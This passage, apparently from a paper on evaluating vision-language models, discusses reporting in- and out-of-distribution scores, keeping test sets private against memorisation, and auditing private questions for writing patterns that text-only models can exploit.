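A report should include both in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores. Both must come from the same trained model, and its settings must be chosen before anyone looks at the out-of-distribution results. Research on VQA-CP often broke these two rules. With a current vision-language model, people outside the company that built it may not know what the training data contained, so a benchmark designer can only approximate the in-distribution set with ordinary images and the out-of-distribution set with unusual ones.

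A private test set protects against models that have memorised the questions. Asadi and colleagues call for benchmarks that are private or regularly updated, because companies train models on text from the public web. Kołos and colleagues published 406 of their questions and kept 1,960 for testing. About 29% of their images came from the annotators' own collections, so models are unlikely to have seen them. Testing a commercial model still means sending the questions to the company that runs it, unless the company lets outsiders run the model themselves.

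Keeping test questions private doesn't remove patterns in how they were written. The text-only model that beat radiologists at answering questions about chest X-rays had trained only on other questions produced in the same way. Private questions therefore need the same audit as public ones, and ideally different authors or a different writing method.
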